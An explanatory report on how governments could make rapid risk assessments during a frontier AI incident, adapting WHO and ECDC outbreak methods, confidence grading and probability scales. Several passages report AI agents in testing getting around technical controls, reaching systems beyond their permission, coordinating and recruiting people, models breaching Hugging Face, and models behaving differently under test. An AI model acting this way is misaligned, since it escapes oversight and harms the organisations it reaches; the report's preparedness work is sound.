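# Rapid risk assessment by governments during a frontier AI incident

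## What is a rapid risk assessment, and who would need one in an AI incident?

A rapid risk assessment is a short, structured judgement of how likely an unfolding event is to cause harm and how serious that harm would be. Assessors make it before they have all the facts and revise it as they learn more. Public health agencies developed the practice for outbreaks, when a ministry may have to act on a handful of unexplained deaths. Governments face a similar shortage of facts when something goes wrong with a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time.

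Suppose a developer, the company that trains and runs a frontier AI model, tells a ministry one morning that someone may have copied its newest system. The full investigation will take weeks, but by that evening the official in charge has to choose whether to warn hospitals, ask the company to suspend the model, call allied governments, or hold off. Taking every precaution at once could also do harm, because a false alarm may lead hospitals to disconnect systems that patients need, and suspending the model would cut off every business that has built on it.

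Britain faced a version of this problem in November 2026, after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reported Andy Burnham's view that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools had enabled it. While investigations were still open, Burnham asked for a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. A rapid risk assessment would have given the likelihood that AI tools had enabled the attack and a grade for the supporting evidence. The public statement gave neither, though officials may have seen more in private.

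### What the assessment contains

This report uses the definition of risk in *Rapid Risk Assessment of Acute Public Health Events* (2012), a World Health Organization (WHO) manual written mainly for national health departments. The manual defines risk as the likelihood of an adverse event and the likely magnitude of its consequences "during a specified period". The period is easy to leave out, but a risk grade without one can mislead. If thieves copy a model on Monday, they still need hardware and skill to run it, so the risk to hospitals may be low over the next two days but high over six months. An official who hears only "high" may spend the night on the wrong measures.

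Under the WHO approach, assessors first examine the hazard, exposure and context. The hazard is whatever could cause harm, for instance a model that can find and exploit software flaws. Exposure is who or what the hazard can reach, such as hospitals that run the flawed software. Context covers the conditions that reduce or worsen the harm, including whether a fix exists and whether anyone is on duty to install it. Assessors use these to judge likelihood and consequences, which they combine into a risk level of low, moderate, high or very high.

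Teams separately state a confidence level, which is how much they trust their risk grade given the quality and completeness of the evidence. They can report "high risk, low confidence", which means something different to an official than "moderate risk". With a later tool, described in WHO's *User manual for the Member State Rapid Risk Assessment (MS-RRA) tool*, teams also write down their information gaps.

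Several other documents circulate during an incident, and officials can mistake any of them for a risk assessment. An incident report gives notice that something has happened, and it can contain very little detail. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found that existing US laws on such reports require little more than the date and a brief summary. A forensic investigation uses logs and machines to reconstruct how the intruder got in, what it took, and when it left.

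Attribution, or identifying who was responsible, can come late. In July 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had done it. During those five days, other companies with similar systems needed to know how worried to be, whoever was behind the attack.

A model evaluation measures what a model can do under test conditions. The result depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers put into prompts, tools and computing to get the model's best performance. In July 2026, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. That finding is useful for understanding the hazard, but it doesn't establish who is using the model, against whom, or whether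 the targets can defend themselves.

A rapid assessment draws on whichever of these documents exist and goes ahead without the rest. In its *Operational guidance on rapid risk assessment methodology*, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, the EU's outbreak agency, places it in the "initial stages" of an event, when most of the other documents are missing.

### Weights, safeguards and three kinds of incident

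An official's remaining options depend heavily on where the model is. A model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training, which are stored in ordinary computer files. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help.

Most people use a closed model by sending requests to the developer's servers, without access to its weights. As safeguards, the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, blocks certain inputs and outputs with filters, and monitors what users do. If something goes wrong, the developer can close an account, tighten a filter or switch the service off.

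Someone who steals the weights escapes most of these safeguards. The filters and monitoring stay on the developer's servers, and although refusal training travels with the weights, further training can remove it. When the AI Security Institute tested protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data, it judged the method effective but not necessarily durable against such retraining. No one can recall the stolen copies, a problem that open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, already pose. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes open-weight models as "difficult to control once released".

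Theft of model weights is the first kind of incident an assessor has to be ready for, because the developer cannot shut down a stolen copy. The remaining measures mostly address exposure and context, such as fixing vulnerable software, warning likely targets, and watching for signs that someone is running the model.

In the second kind, people use a model to do harm, through a hosted service, an open-weight model or a stolen copy. The MPs' report cites the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, on rogue actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons. If the model is hosted, access can be suspended and later restored, so an official needs less confidence before asking for a suspension. But a suspension only prevents further use and doesn't undo earlier harm, such as the theft of passwords.

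The third kind is a model acting outside its instructions. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, told Parliament about several cases from the summer of 2026 (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). He said that agents (models that carry out long tasks with little human involvement) had got around technical controls, reached real systems they were not meant to and tried to get real people to act for them. In one case, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days. All the cases arose in testing or development, some with safeguards deliberately reduced. Narayan said that existing security measures and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them.

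"Loss of control" is a narrower term for more serious events. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues use it for situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. They found no clear threshold at which such an event should trigger an emergency response.

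In the first hours, nobody may know which kind of incident they are dealing with. The break-in at Hugging Face could have been carried out by criminals with a capable model. One kind of incident can also turn into another, as when thieves steal a model's weights and then sell access to people who misuse it. An assessment that commits early to a single explanation will probably have to be rewritten, so it makes sense to include two or three and say which the evidence favours.

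### The bodies involved and what they may require

Three government bodies would supply much of the technical judgement on the model itself, and their legal positions differ a good deal.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. It has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). It cannot require developers to do anything. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said in November 2026 that AISI is not a regulator, that its access to models depends on voluntary cooperation, and that Britain lacks powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The New York Times reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained.

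In October the UK government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents occur and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith (2026) reads it much more broadly in an opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, arguing that a developer anywhere in the world could count as a critical supplier if, say, a British energy company used its model, and that ministers could then inspect the developer, demand tests and impose sanctions. How far the amendment reaches will depend largely on the secondary legislation. The Bill had apparently not passed by 30 November, when the Prime Minister's Office said the government "will pass" it.

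The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. Its 2025 mandate, much like AISI's, relies on voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI is smaller than AISI. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that it had about $10 million for 2026 and that the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting models.

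The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the firmest legal basis for acting. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission may demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself, and ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, with fines for developers that fail to comply. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. The Act defines a recall as a measure to get a system returned to its provider, taken out of service or disabled, and a developer can do none of these to a stolen copy. For an official who wants to call allies, the more important provision is one that Arnold and Llerena point out, which lets the Commission share confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements.

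None of these institutes would run the response alone. Cyber security agencies, such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, know which systems are vulnerable and can warn the people who run them. Police forces investigate the theft or attack, and may want to keep the incident quiet when others want to warn the public. Crisis centres, such as Britain's Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms (COBR), bring ministers and departments together. Health agencies join if the danger is biological.

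Britain has begun to plan for this combination. Narayan's September statement committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build the capacity to respond to incidents with AI agents. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the NCSC and AISI are working out how such a response should go. Responsibilities are still changing, however. AISI's website names the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as its parent, but in July Saran's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (2026) reported that department's disbandment.

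### Why the assessor should not also decide

An assessor judges the risk, and a decision-maker, the accountable official or minister, chooses what to do about it. The assessor might answer a technical question, such as whether a stolen model could help someone disable a hospital network. The decision-maker might then have to choose whether to cut off thousands of businesses to halve the chance of that happening. That choice depends on how much risk a society will accept and who should bear the burden of reducing it, and the MPs' report says such choices must rest with a government accountable to Parliament.

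Keeping the assessment separate from the decision also protects the assessment from bias, because someone who has already decided to keep a model running has a reason to find the risk moderate. If the assessment is a separate, dated document that gives its reasons, a later reader can tell whether the evidence was weak or the minister took a risk despite good evidence. WHO calls this defensible decision-making.

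On 30 November, scientists advised on the risk and a politician chose the policy, this time on a broader question than a single incident. The day before, AISI's directors had written to Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). In a transcript published by the MP Liam Byrne (2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*), the Prime Minister reads out their belief that AI capabilities could outrun human control, along with their admission that they "remain highly uncertain". Burnham then set out four principles for international agreement.

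Assessors and the officials who decide on a response should have separate roles, but they should still talk to each other. An assessor who doesn't know what the official is choosing between may answer the wrong question, and WHO expects its assessment teams to recommend measures and rank them. Separation is harder when the assessor is involved in the incident, as AISI was when one of the summer's incidents happened during its own testing. AISI stopped the activity, investigated and published the results, but a body whose own agents have caused an incident is badly placed to be the only judge of how serious it is.

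### How far the outbreak comparison holds

Outbreak agencies are a natural model because they routinely begin knowing little about an event. One example question in the WHO manual concerns pneumonia of unknown cause linked to deaths among health workers. Assessors list the possible causes and narrow them down, much as an AI assessor would have to consider whether a human hacker or a runaway agent was responsible. Harm can also spread in both fields, whether through infection in an outbreak or through copied weights or malicious code in an AI incident. Outbreak assessors expect to revise their assessments as events develop, and WHO's *Rapid risk assessment* describes the process as continuous.

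An AI incident differs from a disease outbreak first in that it may involve an adversary who reacts to public warnings. A criminal who sees a warning may act sooner or choose a target it didn't mention. Outbreak agencies have some familiarity with this problem, since the WHO manual covers deliberate releases, but much of their method relies on quantities that no attacker can change at will, such as incubation periods. A related problem is that models may behave differently in tests than in use, as Somani and colleagues note.

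The company involved in an AI incident also holds much of the evidence. A health authority can usually take a sample from a patient. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI held the most important facts: how strong the test enclosure was, what instructions the models had received, and how long the company took to notice. Arnold and Llerena list these among the questions that the public, and possibly some policymakers, could not answer. A government institute that depends on companies' goodwill must ask the company whose conduct is in question for the material it needs to judge the danger.

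Assessors also lack practice with AI incidents. WHO carried out 113 rapid risk assessments in 2017 alone, according to its *Risk assessments*. With that many cases, an agency can check how often the events it graded as likely happened. Narayan described only a few AI incidents to Parliament, and all came from testing or development, so they are a poor guide to what criminals would do with a stolen model. The Cabinet Office warns that a major incident with AI agents could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are designed to handle, so assessors may also have less time to learn on the job.

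## How do outbreak agencies assess a new event within hours or days?

Outbreak agencies save time by assessing an event in stages. Staff check whether a report is credible, give the event a provisional risk level, and add detail as they learn more. WHO describes the full sequence in its 2012 manual, and two tools it published in 2026 let a health ministry get a first answer within an hour. The EU's outbreak agency has its own version with firmer rules on evidence.

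### From a rumour to a question

An alert may come from a clinic, a news story or a post online, and some alerts are false. Staff begin with triage, a quick check on whether the report describes a real event that could threaten health. WHO suggests five yes-or-no questions. Did an official source report the event? Did several independent sources report it? Does the report include the time, place and people involved? Does it describe the patients' symptoms? Has anyone reported something similar before? A "yes" to any of these makes the event more likely to be real.

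If a rumour is false, staff discard it, though they may still have to respond publicly if, for example, people believe that smallpox has returned. If the event is real but poses no immediate risk, they keep monitoring it. If it might pose an immediate risk, they start a full assessment.

WHO warns that agencies often overlook the next step, choosing the right mix of people. If the cause is unknown or probably isn't an infection, the team may need a toxicologist, a vet or a radiation specialist from the start. It also needs someone who knows the area, and preferably a communications specialist.

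The team then agrees on its questions and ranks them, leaving the less urgent ones for later or for another team. The main question is what risk the event poses to a particular population, but narrower questions can be more useful. If children die after taking a painkiller syrup that contains diethylene glycol, a toxic solvent, WHO suggests asking whether anyone sells the syrup abroad, formally or informally. Officials dealing with a stolen AI model would need to ask a similar question about copies of the model. The team can also ask about the response. In an outbreak of hand, foot and mouth disease among nursery children, it might ask how a quarantine would affect transmission and what other consequences it would have.

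### Hazard, exposure and context

WHO compares hazard assessment to a doctor's diagnosis. If people with HIV suddenly stop responding to treatment, the list of possible causes might include drug resistance, counterfeit or expired medicine, a second infection, and patients sharing or missing doses. Each new fact, such as the patients' ages or the time between exposure and illness, moves a cause up or down the list.

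To assess exposure, the team estimates how many people the hazard has reached and how many of them are susceptible. For an infection, the estimate depends on how it spreads, its incubation period, who has been vaccinated, and the basic reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune.

People with scientific training tend to concentrate on the hazard and neglect the context, according to WHO. For Japanese encephalitis, a virus that mosquitoes carry to people from pigs and water birds, WHO recommends sources such as rainfall records, maps of bird migration and economic studies of pig farming, as well as gene databases. Context also affects how to interpret the case count, since a low count in a district with few working clinics may only mean that most patients never saw a doctor.

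Teams usually work on hazard, exposure and context at the same time, since much of the information overlaps.

### Turning the evidence into a risk level

Early in an outbreak there are rarely enough data for a calculation, so the risk level comes from the team's expert opinion. To structure the discussion, WHO offers a matrix with five levels of likelihood on one side and five levels of consequences on the other. It describes the likelihood levels in words and gives these probabilities as examples:

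| Likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Under 5% |
| Unlikely | 5–29% |
| Likely | 30–69% |
| Highly likely | 70–94% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

An official who sees only the words could easily misread them, because "likely" can mean a probability as low as 30% and "unlikely" can mean one above 25%.

The team rates an event's consequences from minimal to severe. A minimal rating means the event has little effect on people or services and routine measures are enough. A severe rating means it severely harms a large population, badly disrupts normal life and requires many extra measures, most of them expensive. The team should consider economic, political and environmental effects along with illness and death.

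Each risk level calls for a different response. Routine programmes can handle a low risk. For a moderate risk, officials must specify who is responsible for the response and add specific measures, such as closer monitoring or extra vaccination. A high risk needs the attention of senior managers, who may set up a command structure and approve measures with significant side effects. For a very high risk, they should respond immediately, even outside working hours, and have the command structure running within hours.

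The team can use the same matrix to compare control measures by rating how likely each one is to prevent further spread and how much disruption it would cause. The best choice is normally a measure that will probably work and has modest side effects. But WHO accepts measures with only a limited chance of success if the risk is high or confidence is low, so weak evidence can be a reason to do more.

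### Twenty-two cases near a border

WHO works through an example in which a local health worker reports 22 cases of severe respiratory disease, seven of them fatal, from three villages. The patients entered hospital over the past 17 days. The area is the poorest in the country and lies 8 km from a border. Many clinics charge a fee, so people treat mild illness themselves, and local people strongly believe that sorcery causes strange diseases. The team has to judge how likely further severe cases are and how serious the consequences would be.

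New cases are still appearing after 17 days, nobody has identified the cause or how it spreads, and the official count probably misses mild cases. The team concludes that further cases are highly likely if nobody acts.

Seven deaths among 22 patients is a fatality ratio of 32%. The true ratio is probably lower because mild cases are missing from the count. If 78 were missed, for example, the ratio would be 7%, which is still very high for a respiratory disease. The hospitals are already struggling, fear of sorcery could lead to unrest, and the disease could cross the border. The team rates the consequences as severe.

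In the matrix, "highly likely" and "severe" give a high risk. The team has only low to medium confidence in this rating, because nobody knows whether the health worker examined the patients or passed on a rumour. The rating still gives senior managers grounds to consider a command structure and prepare further measures, even though the team doesn't know what the disease is.

The example pairs the likelihood of a small event with the consequences of a large one, which may overstate the risk. An AI institute should avoid copying this flaw. One more patient would count as "further cases", but WHO reserves "severe" for serious harm to a large population, which is surely less likely. The question also has no time limit, although WHO's definition of risk requires one. A better question would be how likely the disease is to reach hospitals across the border within 30 days, and what would happen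 if it did.

### A first answer within an hour

A full assessment takes a team, but at first only a duty officer may be available. WHO surveyed 19 member states about their needs in 2023, and countries from all its regions tested two new tools in 2024. WHO published the shorter tool, the *Quick and Immediate Risk Assessment (QIRA) algorithm*, in February 2026.

QIRA takes less than an hour, according to WHO's *National health emergency alert and response framework* (2025). Staff go through a series of linked questions, answering "yes", "no" or "unknown", until they arrive at a risk level. WHO's *User manual for the Quick and Immediate Risk Assessment (QIRA) algorithm* groups the assessment into five domains:

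- whether the hazard is a high-threat one
- exposure
- severity
- potential spread and scale
- capacity to respond, including any vulnerabilities

Each risk level has a list of possible actions, such as starting a fuller assessment, that officials agree on in advance and each country can adapt. This means officials don't have to debate during an event what a "high" rating should trigger, but the actions are generic, so they can't deal with the particulars of the event.

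In urgent cases staff may use QIRA before they have fully verified the event. WHO is less clear in another edition of the manual, where it presents QIRA as a tool for verified signals or events. A government that adapted QIRA for AI incidents would have to decide whether to allow its use before verification, because confirming that someone has stolen a model could take weeks.

The longer tool, MS-RRA, is for a multidisciplinary team and takes up to 48 hours. In WHO's *Member State Rapid Risk Assessment tool* (2026), WHO recommends it mainly for events that may have serious consequences, need further follow-up and don't already have a prescribed response. The team fills in a five-part worksheet:

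- the scope of the assessment
- the likelihood that the event will get worse
- its potential impact
- the risk level
- the confidence level

It then summarises its findings for a wider audience. Unlike QIRA's actions, the recommendations are specific to the event, because the team develops them while it assesses likelihood and impact.

So far there is more evidence that people can use these tools than that the tools give accurate results. In the 2024 pilots, users found QIRA practical and simple, and WHO says the countries involved are building it into their routine work. In October 2025, WHO held the first in-country training on both tools in Brunei, where nearly 50 people practised on scenarios such as a gas leak and a dengue outbreak. Neither the pilots nor the training shows how often a fuller assessment confirms a risk level reached in an hour.

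### The European tool

The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) relies more on fixed questions and less on open discussion. Under its *Operational tool on rapid risk assessment methodology* (2019), a team defines its risk questions, collects and validates information about the event, searches the literature, and appraises the evidence. The team then estimates the risk by answering seven yes-or-no questions.

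Four of these questions concern probability: whether the disease has a route into EU countries, whether people there are likely to be exposed, whether they are highly susceptible, and whether the disease is likely to spread among them. The others concern impact: whether the illness is severe, how many people are affected, and whether effective treatments and controls exist. The team combines probability and impact in a matrix, and repeats the assessment for any group at special risk, such as people with weak immune systems.

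ECDC asks for at least two or three sources that agree, for example two experts, or an expert and a published study. A lead expert grades the evidence behind each answer, and the team bases its confidence level on those grades. Experts should say whether they are relying on research, past experience or opinion.

When the team doesn't know an answer, ECDC tells it to move to the higher risk level. For WHO's 22 respiratory cases, transmission and treatment would both be unknown, and each would raise the assessed risk level. This is a sensible precaution if most answers are known. In the first hours of an AI incident, most might be unknown. The same rule could then lead to a high rating for nearly every incident, which wouldn't help an official decide which to deal with first.

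The questions also overlap, so a disease can score twice for spreading fast, once under the probability of transmission and again under the number of people affected. *Towards more transparent risk assessment of communicable diseases* (2025) starts from the ECDC tool and proposes new definitions of probability and impact.

Governments can adapt the tool to new questions. In May 2020 Italy based a COVID-19 monitoring system on it, redefining probability as the chance of uncontrolled transmission and impact as an unsustainable burden on hospitals. The system used data the country already collected and cost nothing extra to set up. A government AI institute would need to make similar substitutions, but would have far less routine data.

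### What starts each clock

Outbreak agencies publish time limits for many of these steps, but the limits start from different moments. The best known comes from the International Health Regulations, the treaty under which countries report outbreaks to WHO. A country must notify WHO within 24 hours of its own assessment of the event.

To assess a new event, officials ask whether it has a serious impact on public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to travel or trade restrictions. According to the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), a country must report any event that meets two of these criteria. Countries must always report four diseases, including smallpox and SARS.

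The 24-hour deadline for notifying WHO starts only once a country has assessed the event, so a country could spend a week on the assessment and still meet the deadline. Under the International Health Regulations, national authorities should be able to assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours, which partly limits this delay.

WHO's *Emergency response framework* (2024) gives the limits for its own staff. ECDC's turnaround comes from its 2011 *Operational guidance on rapid risk assessment methodology*; the 2019 tool gives only a "limited time frame".

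| Step | Time limit | The clock starts when |
|---|---|---|
| A country notifies WHO | 24 hours | the country has assessed the event |
| A country verifies a report | 24 hours | WHO asks it to |
| WHO assesses the risk | Ideally 72 hours | the country or WHO has verified the event |
| WHO decides the scale of its response | 24 hours | its assessment finds a high or very high risk |
| WHO appoints an incident manager | 24 hours | it has decided the scale of its response |
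| WHO informs the UN Secretary-General | 48 hours | its assessment finds a very high global risk |
| ECDC assesses the risk | Usually 24 to 48 hours | staff have verified the event |

The time limits for each step add up to six days, from WHO asking a country about a rumour to appointing someone to manage the response. To move sooner, WHO can assess an event that the country hasn't verified, and it can spend up to $50,000 from an emergency fund on early action before it decides the scale of its response. Under its "no regrets" policy, WHO sends the staff and money that an emergency seems to need and doesn't blame anyone if less would have been enough.

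Two other rules in the framework would suit an AI institute. WHO doesn't need the affected country's approval for its assessment, even if it uses the country's data. An institute could ask for the same independence from the developer whose model it is assessing. WHO also decides the scale of its response separately from the risk level, in a call between its country, regional and headquarters staff. For example, a dangerous outbreak in a country with strong hospitals may need little help from WHO.

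Agencies continue assessing an event after the response begins. On 26 May 2026, WHO published the second version of its assessment of an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Two weeks later it published a third version, which also covered neighbouring countries.

Unlike these limits, the 7-1-7 target also covers the time before anyone notices an outbreak. The public health organisation Resolve to Save Lives and its partners proposed it in 2021. Under the target, a country has seven days to detect an outbreak after it emerges, one day to notify the public health authorities, and seven more to complete the early response, which includes a first risk assessment.

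Countries often miss the target for detection, notification and early response. Bochner and colleagues examined 41 public health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda for a 2023 study in *The Lancet Global Health*. Authorities detected 54% of the events within a week, reported 71% within a day and completed the early response on time in 49%. They met all three parts of the target in only 27%. Countries did best on notification, the step to which most reporting rules apply. A faster assessment method would not have helped with the events that went unnoticed for more than a week.

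### Omicron, day by day

In November 2021, several agencies assessed a new variant of the COVID-19 virus within days, before they had much evidence about the people it infected.

The earliest confirmed infection then known to WHO came from a specimen collected on 9 November. Over the next two weeks, cases rose in Gauteng, the South African province that includes Johannesburg, and a private laboratory noticed that a common PCR test was failing to detect one of the virus's genes. By 23 November, scientists in South Africa and Botswana had sequenced the variant and found an unusually large number of mutations, many of them in the spike protein, which most vaccines target.

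South Africa reported the variant to WHO on 24 November and announced it publicly on 25 November. That day, the UK Health Security Agency designated it a variant under investigation, and British ministers announced that they would suspend flights from six southern African countries.

On 26 November WHO convened its technical advisers, classified the variant as "of concern" and named it Omicron. It cited preliminary evidence that the variant carried a higher risk of reinfection. ECDC published its own assessment the same day. It considered further spread in Europe highly probable and thought the impact could be very high, since the Delta variant was already causing a new wave of cases. It put the overall risk at high to very high.

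Britain confirmed its first two Omicron cases on 27 November. On 28 November WHO said it was not yet clear whether the variant spread more easily than others or caused more severe disease. The next day it rated the overall global risk as very high, while stressing that much remained uncertain.

Better analysis could not have resolved those uncertainties at the time. Cases in Gauteng had been low before the rise, so a few large gatherings might have explained some of the increase. Laboratories had to grow the virus and test it against blood samples to find out whether existing antibodies still worked, and the first results came out on 7 December. Severity took longer to assess, because patients reach hospital days or weeks after infection and many of the early cases were in young people. The first large analyses suggested that Omicron patients were less likely to need hospital care than Delta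 patients, but they appeared around 22 December, and officials who waited for them would have delayed their response by four weeks.

Much of the speed came from earlier preparation. PCR tests had failed to detect the same gene in the Alpha variant a year before, so scientists knew they could track Omicron with a routine test instead of sequencing every sample. South Africa had been running a national sequencing network since 2020. WHO already had a definition of a "variant of concern" and a standing group of advisers to apply it. Assessors also knew the virus well and could compare the new mutations with those of earlier variants. A government AI institute would be in a similar position if it had already tested the stolen model or a close predecessor.

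Even so, about two weeks passed between the first known specimen and the discovery of the variant, twice the seven days the 7-1-7 target allows for detection. Notification then took about a day.

South Africa's quick report led dozens of countries to restrict travel from the region, against WHO's advice. The South African government complained that they were punishing it for being good at detecting variants. The restrictions may have given other governments some time to prepare, but they also gave the next country to find a variant a reason to delay its report.

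## How do assessors state how sure they are?

When WHO rated the global risk from Omicron as very high in November 2021, it also stressed how much it didn't know. Officials needed to hear both, because the rating alone would have sounded certain and a list of unknowns alone would have given them little reason to act.

Assessors therefore state their confidence separately from likelihood and consequences. People easily confuse confidence with likelihood, because in ordinary speech "sure" can describe either. For example, anyone can put the chance of a coin landing heads at 50% with high confidence, since further study of the coin won't change the figure. Someone might also give an unfamiliar company a 50% chance of surviving the year, but with low confidence, since reading its accounts could change the estimate to 10% or 90%.

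If assessors merge the three statements, "moderate risk" could mean either that they understand a moderate threat well or that a severe threat is possible and nobody has checked.

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, also split confidence itself into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how much reasonable people could disagree about the probability, and how far new information could change it. After a suspected theft of model weights, for instance, the network logs might be incomplete, experts might disagree about what the thieves could do, and a forensic result might be due the next morning. They found in an experiment that each part separately affected how national security professionals evaluated high-stakes decisions.

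### How health agencies grade their evidence

WHO uses a confidence scale from very low to very high. In WHO's examples, an assessment would have medium to high confidence if hospital doctors had described the cases in detail, a response team had investigated how people were exposed, and local leaders had explained conditions in the area. It would have low or very low confidence if it was based on a newspaper report of vague symptoms that no other source had confirmed, and the team was relying on one colleague's general knowledge.

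WHO stresses that low confidence reflects the information available at the time, not a poor assessment by the team. Managers need to accept this too, because an assessor who expects blame for admitting low confidence has a reason to overstate their confidence or wait for better evidence.

ECDC grades evidence by how likely further research is to change the assessment. Evidence is good if a change is unlikely, satisfactory if a change is possible, and unsatisfactory if a change is very likely. Medicine has more elaborate grading systems, but they depend on published research such as randomised trials. The *Operational guidance on rapid risk assessment methodology* explains that assessors can't apply these systems directly when time and evidence are limited.

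ECDC's lowest confidence level applies to cases with little good evidence, conflicting experts and no experience of similar incidents. Public Health England's *Risk assessment framework for SARS-CoV-2 variants* (2021) uses almost the same wording. Many AI incidents would start at this level because so few have happened. ECDC raises the risk level when it doesn't know an answer, so a "high" rating can reflect either strong evidence of danger or a lack of evidence. Readers need the confidence level to tell which.

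A single confidence level can still hide a lot. Public Health England's successor graded each feature of a new variant separately, as in the UK Health Security Agency's *Risk assessment for SARS-CoV-2 variant* (2021), dated 8 December:

| Feature of Omicron | Rating | Confidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Red | High | It was outgrowing Delta |
| Immune evasion | Red | Moderate | Existing immunity gave less protection against infection |
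| Transmissibility | Amber | Low | It was at least as transmissible as Delta |
| Severity | None | None | There were insufficient data |

The agency was sure that Omicron was outgrowing Delta but unsure why. Omicron could have been more transmissible, better at evading immunity, or both. Officials could prepare for a surge of infections without knowing the reason, but they couldn't yet estimate how many patients would need hospital beds. In its update of 12 January 2022, when Omicron was already dominant, the agency still had low confidence in its transmissibility rating.

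An AI institute could grade the parts of an incident in the same way: whether thieves have a complete copy of the model, what the model can do, whether anyone is running it, and how well likely targets can defend themselves.

An institute should avoid one feature of the British scale, though. The scale's rating for immune evasion rises as the evidence moves from structural data to laboratory experiments to frequent reinfections, so a dangerous variant could get a lower rating because nobody had tested it yet. An institute that copied this might rate an untested AI model as safer than a tested one.

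### What intelligence agencies mean by "likely"

An AI incident would probably bring health, cyber security and intelligence officials into the same meeting, and they may use the same words for different probabilities.

American intelligence agencies have had a particular reason to standardise how they express confidence. Their flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes contained unexplained confidence statements, according to the US National Intelligence University. Congress responded to that estimate and the 9/11 attacks with a 2004 law requiring reviews of how well analysts express uncertainty.

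The current US rules for stating uncertainty are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out Britain's equivalent, the Probability Yardstick.

| US term | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
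|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

The British ranges have gaps between them, so an analyst who estimates 38% must round up or down.

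An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" to an American intelligence analyst, a "realistic possibility" to a British one, and "likely" under WHO's scale, where that word starts at 30%. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 60–90% for NATO, 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), and 66–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. An AI institute should choose one scale before an incident and print the percentages every time it uses a term from that scale.

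British analysts give a separate confidence rating of high, moderate or low. The rating depends on the quality of their information, how rigorously they have analysed it, and how complex and changeable the situation is. They also briefly explain what remains uncertain and, where appropriate, how to increase confidence.

American analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The UK Health Security Agency (2023) did so in September 2023, when it described a new variant as "likely" to evade antibodies about as well as an existing one, then added "(moderate confidence)". A hurried reader could mistake the confidence level for a second hedge and think the outcome less probable than "likely" implies.

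The US directive has two other rules that would suit an AI institute. Analysts should name the findings that would change their judgement, and they shouldn't avoid difficult judgements to reduce their chance of being wrong.

### Whether readers understand the words

A standard scale helps only if readers know it. In an early CIA survey, 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers broadly agreed on what "likely" and "probable" meant, but not on what "possible" meant.

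Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested how best to present the American scale. They randomly assigned 924 members of the public to one of four formats and showed them eight sentences from US intelligence reports. For each sentence, participants gave a minimum, a maximum and a best estimate of the probability the writer had in mind. The researchers then measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if the official range was 5–20% and someone answered 1–15%, the ranges shared 10 percentage points out of a total span of 19, an overlap of 53%.

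| What participants saw | Average overlap | Best estimates within the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Words with a link to the official table | 39% | 64% |
| Words that showed the range under the mouse pointer | 40% | 65% |
| Words with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Printing the numerical range beside the probability word roughly doubled the overlap. Giving people a link to the table helped much less, partly because fewer than half of them opened it. Readers would probably also skip a glossary at the back of an AI risk assessment.

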